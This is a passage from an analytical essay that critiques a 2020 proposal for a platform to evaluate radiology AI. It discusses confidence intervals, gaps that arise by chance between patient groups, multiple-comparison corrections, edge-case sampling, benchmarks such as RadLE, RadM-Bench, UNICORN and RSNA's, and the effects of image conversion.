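### What 30 or 100 positives can show

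A sensitivity measured on a sample comes with a margin of error, and for small samples the margin is wide. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down here. With 27 of 30 cases found, its upper limit is 101%.

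| Positives in the group | Observed sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

With 30 positives, the AI's true sensitivity could be as low as 75% or close to 100%. The AUC estimate is a little more precise because it also uses the negatives. By the usual formula of Hanley and McNeil, an AUC of 0.93 from 30 positives and 570 negatives has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 0.99.

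Comparing two groups is harder than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. If the AI's true sensitivity is 90% in one cell and 80% in another, a test with 100 positives in each will find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Finding it four times out of five takes about 200 positives in each. The target of 100 positives per cell in the calculation above is therefore low, since any hospital would want to know about a ten-point gap.

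### Gaps that appear by chance

The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Take an AI with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% in ten countries, and test it on 50 positives from each. The ten measured scores will differ, and the gap between the best and the worst will be about 13 points on average. Under a normal approximation,

$$\text{expected gap} \approx d_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $d_K$ is the average distance between the largest and smallest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.13 for two draws, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. Here the square root is 4.2 points, and 3.08 times that is 13.

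Someone who splits the same 500 positives in different ways gets very different gaps, although the AI is equally good for everybody:

| Split by | Positives in each group | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 250 | 2 points |
| Age band | 100 | 7 points |
| Country | 50 | 13 points |

A reader of the platform's results page could easily conclude from this that location matters most and sex hardly matters. Even the full 10,000 positives would not remove the problem, because with 100 cells of 100 positives each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best cell and the worst.

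A press release about a country where the AI "fails" could be based on a gap caused by chance alone. The easiest safeguard is to report the gap expected by chance next to the observed gap, as Lotfinia and colleagues did for their chest X-ray models.

### Four statistical remedies

Resampling by patient gives a realistic margin of error when patients contribute several images each. The software draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeps all the images of each patient it draws. It recalculates the score, repeats the process about 1,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Counting images as if they came from separate patients makes the margin too narrow. If 100 positive images come from 25 patients with four images each, and the AI's errors within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the images carry about as much information as 40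 independent ones. The interval around a sensitivity of 90% is then 77% to 96%, rather than 83% to 94%. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the gap in false positive rate expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when they resampled patients as when they counted images.

However, resampling patients can't make up for having too few hospitals. If all the Ghanaian images come from one clinic in Accra, the confidence interval applies only to that clinic.

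The proposed platform would publish 42 AUCs for each condition, so its tests for differences would need a correction for multiple comparisons. Without one, testing each AUC at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms per condition, and 25 over the 12 conditions, even for an AI that was equally accurate for everyone. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits false alarms but can miss real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient, and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05 \times i/m$, where $i$ is its place in the list, and flags that difference and all those before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30, Bonferroni flags one difference and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four.

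Either correction also makes a real gap harder to detect. A missed gap can hurt patients, while a false alarm means some extra checking for a hospital, so a platform should still show the gaps that are no longer statistically significant after correction and mark them as unconfirmed.

The size of a disparity also needs correcting, quite apart from its significance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries, including the gap between best and worst, all overstate how much a model's performance differs between groups. For one summary, the variance of the scores across groups, they could calculate the excess exactly. It is the average sampling variance of the group scores, so it can simply be subtracted:

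$$\hat V = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the observed variance of the $K$ group scores. Suppose ten countries with 50 positives each have sensitivities of 96, 94, 92, 92, 90, 90, 88, 88, 86 and 84%. The gap between the highest and lowest is 12 points, but the observed variance is 13.3 (in squared percentage points), and sampling alone would produce about 17.8. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and these data give no evidence that the countries differ.

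Resampling the data to put a margin of error around that estimate adds more noise, so each resampled variance is too high again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a second term, and call the result the double-corrected estimator. They ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups of 50 people each, in which the model performed equally well for every group, so the true variance was zero. The 95% intervals from ordinary resampling and from a single correction never contained zero, while the double-corrected interval did 99.7% of the time. For a real model that predicts income from US census records, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in sensitivity between races and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

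Lum and colleagues also object to the common habit of dropping small groups from the analysis, because it removes the people whom a fairness audit is supposed to look after. Partial pooling offers a way to keep them. It moves each group's score towards the overall average, and moves it further the fewer cases the group has:

$$\hat\theta_k = w_k\,\hat p_k + (1 - w_k)\,\bar p, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}$$

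$\bar p$ is the overall average, $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of the group's score and $\tau^2$ is the true variance between groups, which Lum and colleagues' method can estimate. Suppose the average sensitivity is 90%, $\tau$ is 5 points, and a group's measured sensitivity is 80%:

| Positives in the group | Weight on the group's own score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 88% |
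| 50 | 58% | 84% |
| 500 | 93% | 81% |

Pooled estimates are closer to the truth than raw ones on average, but for a particular small group they can be much too high. For example, an AI that finds only 80% of cases in women over 80 in Ghana might get a pooled score of 88% because few Ghanaian hospitals sent images. Any pooled score should therefore appear beside the raw count, in this case 8 of 10 cases found.

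A fuller version models country, sex and age together. It needs about 15 numbers, one for the average and the rest for the effects of each attribute, instead of 100 separate scores. Ruffle and colleagues used a model of this family for software that outlines brain tumours, with separate terms for each patient and each piece of software and six clinical and demographic factors. These factors explained between 2% and 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure, and much of the rest came from differences between individual patients that they didn't capture. On the platform, country, sex and age may also leave much of the variation unexplained. A model with only those three attributes also assumes that their effects add up, so if the AI fails specifically on old women with a type of scanner common in one country, the model will average out the failure.

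### Falling back to coarser categories

*A Standardized Radiograph-Agnostic Framework and Platform For Evaluating AI Radiological Systems* (2020), by Akogo's group at minoHealth AI Labs, describes dropping the finer categories and showing only the broader ones as a fallback when data are scarce. It gives no minimum number of images for keeping a finer category.

The fallback does stop the platform from publishing a score based on six patients. But the broader score comes with a reassuringly narrow interval and may describe somebody else. Suppose West Africa has 300 positives, 260 from Nigeria and 40 from Ghana:

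| | Positives | Found by the AI | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 260 | 240 | 92% | 88% to 95% |
| Ghana | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| West Africa | 300 | 270 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

A developer in Ghana would see the 90%. But the whole interval for Ghana lies below the regional score, so 40 positives are enough to show that something is probably wrong there, though not how bad the problem is.

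The fallback also undermines the platform's purpose. Countries with few radiologists and few contributing hospitals would be the first to lose their own scores, and Akogo's group was most worried about those countries. It would be better to show every group that has any positives, with its count and interval, and to label those below a fixed number with something like "too few cases to judge". The regional score could still appear next to the group's own. Even an empty or nearly empty cell is useful, because a health ministry can see from it that the software has had little or no testing on its population.

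### Kinds of edge case

Akogo's group wanted AI to work in "all edge and diverse cases radiologists encounter" but did not define edge cases. There are at least five kinds, each difficult to test for a different reason.

| Kind | Example | Difficulty for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | A condition in 1 of 10,000 patients | Finding 30 cases takes about 300,000 consecutive patients |
| Atypical anatomy | A heart on the right side, or a lung that a surgeon has removed | Radiologists may not record it in a form that anyone can search for |
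| Implants and devices | A pacemaker, an artificial hip, a chest drain | The device can give away the diagnosis, as a drain does for a collapsed lung |
| Poor image quality | A tilted, underexposed bedside X-ray | The panel that picks the edge cases also rejects poor images |
| Borderline findings | A 4 mm nodule, a slightly enlarged heart | Radiologists disagree, so the reference standard is itself uncertain |

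The fourth row shows a conflict within the proposal. The same panel is supposed to keep image quality high and retain edge cases, but an X-ray of a patient too ill to sit up straight is a poor image, and the AI will have to read such images every day on a hospital ward.

Testers can get such cases into a test set in several ways. Consecutive sampling takes every patient in order of arrival. It includes edge cases, such as bad images, as often as they occur in practice, so it gives the only direct measure of how the AI will do in an ordinary week. However, it yields almost no rare diseases. Sourlos and colleagues consider it usually unfeasible to collect a large enough sample of these and mention synthetic images as a substitute, but warn that researchers are still working out what biases such images introduce. Synthetic images may be acceptable for training, but they are risky for testing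 because the AI's score would depend on how accurately the image generator depicted the disease.

In deliberate enrichment, the tester searches an archive for the finding and takes as many cases as needed. This is fast, but a search of radiologists' reports returns only the cases that a radiologist noticed. The hardest cases, which everybody missed, remain among the negatives.

In expert choice, the panel method in the proposal, specialists pick cases they expect to be difficult. This can cover all five kinds with a few dozen images, but the score depends heavily on who chooses the cases and doesn't estimate performance in any population.

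A stress test changes one thing about ordinary images. ITU describes one on COVID-Next, the chest X-ray model from the group's trial audit, in which testers gradually increased the compression of the test images. Accuracy dropped notably once the compression ratio fell below 0.10. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, a modest number of images is enough to detect a drop. Although testers can also blur or rotate images, they cannot add a convincing rare tumour, so this method does not make up for a shortage of rare cases.

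### Why an enriched set can't give real predictive values

A hospital can correct the positive predictive value from an enriched set by putting its own prevalence into the formula if the excess of sick patients is the only distortion. But enrichment with hard cases also changes the sensitivity and false positive rate used in the formula.

Suppose an AI detects 95% of easy positives and 60% of hard ones, and raises false alarms on 5% of easy negatives and 40% of hard ones. In practice, 5% of patients have the finding, and a tenth of both positives and negatives are hard. The test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and half of each group are hard.

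| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set as it stands | 77.5% | 22.5% | 78% |
| Test set, corrected for prevalence only | 77.5% | 22.5% | 15% |
| Actual practice | 91.5% | 8.5% | 36% |

The raw figure is far too high, and the corrected one is far too low. To get 36%, the tester has to score easy and hard cases separately and weight each score by that group's share of cases in practice. Those shares can be measured in a consecutive sample but not in an enriched set. Testing therefore needs both kinds of set, kept separate. The consecutive set is for predictive values and for scores by country, sex and age, and the enriched set is for edge cases, each labelled by kind. The proposal mixes the two, which makes the results unreliable for both purposes.

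### Benchmarks built from hard cases

Since 2025, researchers have built several test sets of hard radiology cases and used them to test mostly general-purpose chatbots and some open medical models. These models can name any disease, whereas the proposed platform would test classifiers for particular conditions. The results are still a good guide to what such test sets can and can't measure.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) consists of 50 expert-level cases from several types of imaging. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the same team's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% in its web version and 57% on average over three runs through the API.

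The headline comparison with trainees is unreliable, because the difference between 51% and 45% is only three cases, and the Wilson interval for 51% of 50 cases is about 38% to 64%. The three similar runs (26, 29.5 and 30 points out of 50), which Datta and colleagues took as confirmation that the result was stable, show that the model answers these 50 cases consistently. They are little evidence of how it would do on another 50. The gap between the model and the radiologists is large enough to remain convincing despite these problems. Datta and colleagues call the set "spectrum biased", meaning that it deliberately leaves out easy cases, so neither 51% nor 83% represents accuracy in routine practice.

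Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven chatbots on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics. Experts had chosen each case because it contained something likely to defeat pattern matching, such as a hidden second finding, an implant that decides the treatment, or a history that contradicts the image. Only 47 of the 224 answers passed, and all seven systems failed the same 11 cases. The two best systems each passed 8 cases (25%, with a Wilson interval of 13% to 42%) and the two worst each passed 5. Sharma and colleagues compared best and worst with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one system passed and the other failed. There were 11 such cases, of which the better system passed 7 and the worse system passed 4. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.55), and Sharma and colleagues rightly declined to rank the systems.

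Some of the failure comes from the design. In the 11 multiple-choice cases, several of the wrong options were answers the systems had given when asked the open question, which makes it less surprising that most systems picked the same wrong option in nine of those cases. The format also mattered. In the six cases that appeared as both multiple-choice and open questions, 16 of the 42 pass-or-fail verdicts changed between the two.

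The most instructive benchmark for the platform is RadM-Bench, from *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), because it includes both kinds of case. Half of its 720 cases are published teaching cases in English, 46% of them rare diseases. The other half are randomly selected routine cases from a Chinese hospital, 9% of them rare. Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written which answer, graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3. These are the average scores of six of the ten models when they had the patient's history and key images:

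| Model | Teaching cases | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.48 | 0.75 |

On the teaching cases, o3 looks more than twice as good as InternVL3. On the routine cases, the six models perform almost equally well, and most of the remaining differences are within the margins of error (about 0.1 either way). These models are old, but the lesson about case selection still applies. A hospital that bought software based on its score on the teaching cases would have found that its advantage largely disappeared in daily work.

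Rare diseases were not consistently harder for the models. On the teaching cases, all ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones when they had images, with o3 scoring 1.26 against 1.04. Developers may have trained the models on these public cases, and teaching files favour textbook examples. On the routine cases, five models did better on rare diseases and five did worse, but there were only 31 rare cases. The lower scores on routine cases were probably not due to language, because translating the Chinese histories into English lowered all ten models' scores further. A platform that took its edge cases from published teaching files could therefore end up with a test easier than ordinary work.

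According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the second version of RadLE, from 2026, has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each answer. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, got 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and nearly matched the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often. This scoring suits edge cases, because the safe response to an image unlike anything in the training data is to pass it to a radiologist. The proposal's answer file has no room for a confidence rating, and its column accepts only a class, which forces the AI to guess.

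## One platform for every type of imaging

The fourth premise is that one platform can serve every imaging modality. Akogo's group called its design "radiograph-agnostic", which could mean any of three things:

- Shared infrastructure: hospitals deposit images, and developers submit their AI and collect results, in one place.
- A shared protocol: testers break results down by the same patient groups and use the same statistics, whatever the type of scan.
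- One score: a single number sums up how well a model does on X-rays, CT, MRI and everything else.

Shared infrastructure already works. A shared protocol works well for patient groups and statistics, but less well for anything that depends on the images. A single score is of little use to a hospital but has some value for comparing general-purpose models.

### A design for classification only

Despite its broader name, the 2020 design would test only image classification, beginning with 12 conditions on chest X-rays. ITU lists metrics for boxes and outlines in its chapter on scoring, but the platform would report only the ROC curve, the AUC and accuracy. The answer file has one row per image and one cell for the class. But an outline would need a label for each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) showing whether it belongs to the tumour, and a CT scan with 512 slices has about 134 million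 voxels. Each detected nodule would need a position and a score, and the number of nodules varies from scan to scan.

These tasks also need their own metrics. The usual one for outlines is the Dice score, which measures overlap and depends heavily on the size of the structure. If the AI draws every outline one pixel too small on all sides, the Dice score is 0.78 for a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels and 0.98 for an organ of 100 × 100 pixels, although the error at the edge is the same.

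For detection, testers often use free-response sensitivity, the share of lesions found at a given number of false marks per scan. A mark on a lung nodule typically counts as a hit if it lies within the nodule's radius of its centre. The tester then averages the sensitivity over seven rates of false marks, as in this invented example:

| False marks per scan | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
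| Nodules found | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

The average is 76%. An ordinary ROC curve can't replace this average because it requires a count of true negatives, and there is no natural way to count the places in a lung where the AI correctly marked nothing.

The simplest metric for measurements is the mean error. If three nodules are 8, 15 and 18 mm wide and the AI measures 9, 14 and 22 mm, the errors are 1, 1 and 4 mm, and the mean is 2 mm. If overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative, the average is +1.3 mm, so this AI tends to measure too large.

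Report writing is the hardest task to score. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public leaderboard for software that drafts chest X-ray reports, with 16 models and eight metrics. One metric, BLEU-2, compares two-word sequences in the draft with those in the radiologist's report. If the radiologist wrote "there is no pleural effusion", the dangerous mistake "there is a pleural effusion" shares two of its four word pairs with the report, while the correct "the pleural spaces are clear" shares none.

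Other metrics on the leaderboard assess meaning. One compares 14 findings that software extracts from both reports, and another uses a language model to check for clinically significant errors. But the 14 findings are for chest X-rays, and the metric based on them is part of the combined metric that Zhang and colleagues use to rank the models. A leaderboard for brain MRI reports would need a different main metric. The private test set is also limited to the US, with 10,000 studies from 67 sites.

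### From 16 bits to 8

Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, which can hold up to 16 bits per pixel (65,536 shades of grey). Much AI software takes JPEG or PNG images with 8 bits per pixel (256 shades). ITU suggests that the loss from converting scans to 8 bits may be negligible, because people can't see so many shades, ordinary monitors can't show them, and doctors usually label images on ordinary monitors.

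This is more convincing for X-rays than for CT. A radiologist reading a CT scan picks a "window", a limited range of intensities to display across the screen's greys, and changes it to look at lung, bone or soft tissue. A 12-bit scan has 4,096 levels. Converting all of them to 8 bits merges every 16 levels into one shade, but the grey and white matter of the brain differ by only about 10 levels. A window 80 levels wide preserves that difference but turns the whole skull white. Any single 8-bit copy therefore loses some detail, and which diseases remain visible depends on the window chosen.

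The loss affects accuracy. In *Pillar-0*, Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a model for CT and MRI that receives several windows of each scan at once, which raised its average AUC on abdominal and pelvic CT scans by 4.6 points out of 100. They also criticise popular benchmarks that cut scans into single slices and store them as 8-bit JPEG files, because such tests can't show whether a model would find a lesion in a full scan.

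RadM-Bench, the chatbot test in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, shows how much the conversion can affect results. A radiologist chose the best window for each patient's disease, and the researchers exported the scan as a compressed video. All eight models that could take every frame scored 5% to 31% lower on the whole scan than on a few key images a radiologist had picked. The lower scores could come from a weakness in reading 3D scans or from damage done by the video format, and the test can't separate the two. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Choosing the window to suit the disease also gave the models help they wouldn't have in a hospital, where nobody knows the disease in advance.

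Compressing images can also cause errors. When researchers at the University of Brasília ran the topic group's stress test of COVID-Next, accuracy stayed close to its usual 94.76% until the files shrank to about a tenth of their original size. Reducing the images to 256 × 256 pixels before compressing them saved far more space but also reduced accuracy significantly. A brain tumour classifier behaved differently in the same kind of test, and ITU warns against extending the results to other cases.

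That warning matters because COVID-Next is an easy case. It shrinks every X-ray before analysing it, which smooths away much of the damage from compression. Software that detects specks of calcium under half a millimetre wide on a mammogram needs the full resolution, and a compression setting that is harmless for COVID-Next could erase them. A single compression rule for all modalities would have to be strict enough for the one most sensitive to compression.

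The topic group also tested a lossless method on a chest CT scan with 512 slices and reported that it cut the file from 134.2 MB to 16.8 MB, compared with 65 MB for the best standard method. But 134.2 MB is the size of 512 slices of 512 × 512 pixels at 8 bits per pixel. The scan had probably lost some of its grey levels before the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method compresses original hospital files.

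The platform could avoid most of these problems by supplying the original DICOM files, with the patient's details removed, and letting each developer convert them. The same conversion will run in the hospital, so its faults should count in the score. However, a thousand 16-bit CT scans with 512 slices each take up about 268 GB, which would take 30 hours to download at 20 megabits per second. Because the proposal has developers download the test images, it suits chest X-rays much better than CT.

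### Shared infrastructure and UNICORN

UNICORN is the closest anyone has come to building one platform for every type of imaging. *Designing UNICORN* (Stegeman, Philipp and colleagues, 2026) describes its 20 tasks, which cover radiology, pathology (tissue under a microscope) and medical text. The test data come from more than 2,400 patients at 17 institutions in eight countries. UNICORN runs on Grand Challenge, a website for medical imaging contests. The test data never leave the site, so developers upload their models to it.

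UNICORN's tasks include classification, detection, outlining, measurement and writing captions, all on one platform. Grand Challenge had already hosted separate contests on prostate MRI, lung nodules on CT and MRI of the spine, and UNICORN reuses data from several of them. The new work was building combined leaderboards and a way to handle different inputs and answers together. On this evidence, one platform can provide the infrastructure for every type of imaging, because registration, storage, submission and reporting are much the same for all of them.

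UNICORN tests foundation models. For images, the test has two steps:

1. The developer's model turns each scan into lists of numbers called embeddings. It doesn't know whether a case is a labelled example or part of the test.
2. The organisers' software trains a small "adaptor" from scratch on the labelled examples, usually 48 per task, and uses it to turn the embeddings of the test cases into answers.

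The developer can't tune the model to each task, so the result depends mostly on how useful its embeddings are. For text tasks, the model instead gets the examples and the test reports together and answers directly.

The drawback of UNICORN is that it isn't suited to testing finished products. Commercial software for lung nodules marks a scan, whereas UNICORN requires embeddings and bans adaptors trained in advance. Stegeman and colleagues acknowledge that these rules kept some of the best specialised models from entering in their original form, and that the time limits (5 to 10 minutes per case for radiology images) exclude very large models. Developers can use UNICORN to learn whether a model is a good starting point, but a hospital buying software needs a test of the software itself, which is what Akogo's group had in mind.

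### A shared protocol

Most of what a platform needs to report results by patient group is the same for every type of scan. Sex, age band, hospital and country mean the same thing for an X-ray and an MRI, and the same methods work for calculating margins of error, resampling by patient and correcting for small groups. If every benchmark used the same age bands, a health ministry could see that both CT and ultrasound lack test data on children. That is very hard to see when each benchmark sets its own bands.

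The common breakdown isn't enough by itself, because each modality has its own ways to fail:

| Modality | Extra breakdown needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Breast density | Dense tissue can hide a tumour, and nearly all patients are women, so a breakdown by sex shows little |
| CT | Contrast phase | Organs and bleeding look different before and after an injection of dye |
| MRI | Sequences and magnet strength | A model may need three kinds of image when the hospital took two |
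| Ultrasound | Operator and machine | The person holding the probe decides what is in the picture |

A protocol with a common core and a short list of extras for each modality would handle this.

UNICORN doesn't report scores by sex, age or country. For the task of outlining lesions on CT, 46.5% of the 725 cases are from women, or about 337, so at least a breakdown by sex was within reach. Its geography is also much narrower for radiology than "eight countries" suggests. Only five of the 20 tasks use radiology images, and all of these are CT or MRI. (Another five radiology tasks use only the text of Dutch reports.) These are the five, with the results of the baseline model that the organisers built from existing public models:

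| Task | Test cases | Came from | Main metric | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a lung nodule is cancer (CT) | 533 | Denmark | AUC | 0.33 |
| Detecting prostate cancer (MRI) | 400 | Netherlands, Norway | Average of AUC and average precision | 0.01 |
| Detecting lung nodules (CT) | 83 | Netherlands | Free-response sensitivity | 0.00 |
| Outlining lesions (CT) | 725 | Netherlands | Mostly Dice | 0.04 |
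| Outlining the lower spine (MRI) | 97 | Netherlands | Dice | 0.01 |

A country score from these data would also be hard to interpret. Every Danish scan belongs to the nodule task and every Norwegian one to the prostate task, so comparing countries would mean comparing diseases. Stegeman and colleagues say most of the test data came from a single academic centre, which limits what UNICORN can show about other hospitals and populations.

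The near-zero results also show that a shared rule can put some types of imaging at a much greater disadvantage than others. The organisers required all adaptors to be small and start from scratch. For detection and outlining, the baseline averaged 0.20 in pathology and 0.02 in radiology. Stegeman and colleagues suggest that the pathology model produces detailed features of small flat tiles, which a simple adaptor can use, while the radiology models work on 3D volumes and didn't provide anything as convenient. The MRI baseline included a program made specifically to outline organs, but the rules removed the part that draws the outlines. A score of 0.01 for the spine therefore doesn't mean that AI can't outline vertebrae.

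### One score for everything

UNICORN combines unlike metrics by first putting each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a task is

$$\text{task score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{trivial}}{\text{best possible} - \text{trivial}}$$

"Model" is the result of the model under test, "trivial" is the result of a program that, for example, always gives the most common answer, and "best possible" is the highest value the metric allows. An AUC of 0.67 becomes (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about a third, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For Dice on the spine, the trivial result is 0, so the score equals the Dice value. The UNICORN score is the unweighted average of the 20 task scores.

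The baseline's overall score was 0.38. Its average was 0.63 on the text tasks, 0.34 on the pathology images and 0.08 on the radiology images. If it had scored zero on every radiology image task, its overall score would still have been 0.36, so someone who saw only that score would hardly notice that the model can't read scans. A developer could add the same 0.105 to the overall score by raising the radiology image average from 0.08 to 0.50 or the text average from 0.63 to 0.89.

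Stegeman and colleagues publish the score for each task and separate leaderboards for pathology, radiology and text, so readers don't have to rely on the total. They also warn that text and image scores aren't directly comparable, because text models may use prompting or fine-tuning while image models stay frozen. But the contest's main result is the leaderboard for all 20 tasks, and a total that needs these caveats is a weak basis for a purchase or a regulator's decision.

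Equal scores on a shared scale can also reflect different quality. Suppose an AI has an AUC of 0.90 for nodules and a Dice score of 0.80 for tumours. Both become 0.80 on the UNICORN scale. If radiologists have an AUC of 0.95 on the nodules, and two radiologists' outlines of the same tumour overlap by only 0.85, no one can reach 1.0. Using the radiologists' results as the top of the scale gives the AI 0.89 for nodules and 0.94 for tumours. Setting the top of the scale is a better use for the test radiologists in the 2020 proposal than deciding how much autonomy an AI should have, although they would have to draw outlines as well as classify images.

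### One modality at a time

By contrast, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) is developing a separate benchmark for each clinical area through RSNA Benchmarks, its initiative for testing the newest AI models. It is starting with emergency CT of the abdomen and plans benchmarks for chest X-ray and brain MRI.

RSNA Benchmarks' *CT Abdomen Benchmark* covers ten categories that emergency radiologists see often, such as appendicitis, bowel obstruction, free air from a perforated organ, and a normal scan. A scan can have more than one diagnosis. Three radiologists read each case independently, and a committee settles any disagreement. Between 5 and 40 hospitals would each supply at least two easy and two hard cases per category, which gives 200 to 1,600 cases. The organisers prefer 500 to 1,000 and plan to release the benchmark in 2027.

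Specialising allows more detail. Radiologists who read these scans every night chose the categories, and they know which harmless conditions look like appendicitis. They can include different contrast phases and rate the difficulty of each case on a scale from 1 to 10. UNICORN has no equivalent detail because its organisers collected existing datasets from 20 unrelated problems.

But specialising doesn't solve the problems of small groups or of averages. With 500 to 1,000 cases, there would be roughly 50 to 100 per category, and about half as many for each sex. The planned metrics aren't broken down by sex or age. The main one is the average AUC over the ten categories, so an AI with an AUC of 0.95 on nine of them and 0.60 on free air would average 0.915, although free air can mean that the patient needs surgery within hours. A combined score hides failures within a modality just as it does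 across modalities. The benchmark also can't give realistic predictive values, because it has equal numbers of easy and hard cases and of cases in each category, although it aims to represent everyday emergency imaging.

RSNA has already published a smaller dataset for chest X-rays. RSNA Benchmarks' *Publications* lists 200 studies, half of them public and half held back, with 12 possible labels. Language models proposed the labels and 17 radiologists checked them, with at least three confirmations per study. A finding that appears in one study in ten would have ten positive cases in the held-back half, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 98%.

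In RSNA's July 2026 webinar *Benchmarking AI in Radiology*, the radiologist Maggie Chung argued that current evaluations are hard to compare because each uses its own data, reference standard and metrics. She wants the field to agree on these and to capture results for subgroups. She is in effect calling for a shared protocol, although the initiative she is part of builds its benchmarks one at a time.

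### Models that read every kind of scan

The case for testing AI across types of imaging is stronger now than in 2020, when most radiology AI did one job on one type of image. A chest X-ray classifier doesn't need to be tested on MRI. But anyone can now upload a mammogram, an ultrasound picture or a CT slice to the same general chatbot, and a developer may base ten products on one pretrained foundation model. If that model is weak on ultrasound, the weakness may carry over into every ultrasound product built on it.

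*Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026) reviewed 67 studies of models trained only on radiology images. Most of the data were brain MRI, CT of the chest and abdomen, and chest X-rays. The studies mainly evaluated models on segmentation and classification, and were inconsistent in reporting whether a model still worked at another centre, on another scanner or with another type of imaging.

A general model's rank also changes with the modality and the task. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) compared foundation models on ultrasound alone. Models pretrained on ultrasound were still ahead at classification, but the best general-purpose models had caught up at outlining. A single score across modalities would not show either result. General and specialised models need to be tested on the same ultrasound tasks, and a general model needs the same kind of test for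 every modality it is claimed to cover.

Agrawal and colleagues show what a shared protocol with separate scores looks like. Radiologists drew up a list of 366 findings, and a language model extracted from each patient's report whether they were present. The researchers then froze every model, trained the same simple classifier on its output for each finding, and reported the average AUC for each type of exam. These are the results for Pillar-0 and for MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on exams from one Californian centre:

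| Exam | Test exams | Pillar-0 | MedGemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT of abdomen and pelvis | 14,230 | 86.4 | 77.9 | 8.5 |
| CT of chest | 10,646 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 7.8 |
| CT of head | 4,906 | 90.1 | 80.2 | 9.9 |
| MRI of breast | 1,585 | 82.9 | 67.1 | 15.8 |

Pillar-0 had an advantage because its training scans came from the same centre as the test scans, but it also beat MedGemma on abdominal CT from Stanford, by 82.2 to 72.6. The last row is the useful one for the platform. MedGemma averages 76 over the four exams, and that average doesn't show that breast MRI is its weakest exam by a wide margin. Because all four exams were tested under the same protocol, their scores can be compared, and reporting them separately shows the weakness.

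If a platform gives general models a single headline score, it should show the lowest task score beside the average. For UNICORN's baseline, the average would be 0.38 and the lowest 0.00. Readers who saw the 0.00 would know to check the table of tasks.

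## Who holds the test data and who runs the test

The proposal's fifth premise is that a shared, independent test gives results that others can trust. Whether they can depends on who holds the images, who runs the software and who calculates the score. An organiser can send the images to the developer, run the developer's model on a hidden set of images, or send the model to the hospitals that hold images. Akogo's group chose to send out the images, which is the weakest of these designs.

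### Sending the images to the developer

Under the 2020 design, the developer has every test image but no diagnoses, and the platform receives just a file of answers. Only the developer watches the software run, so the platform can't verify which model produced the answers, or whether any model did.

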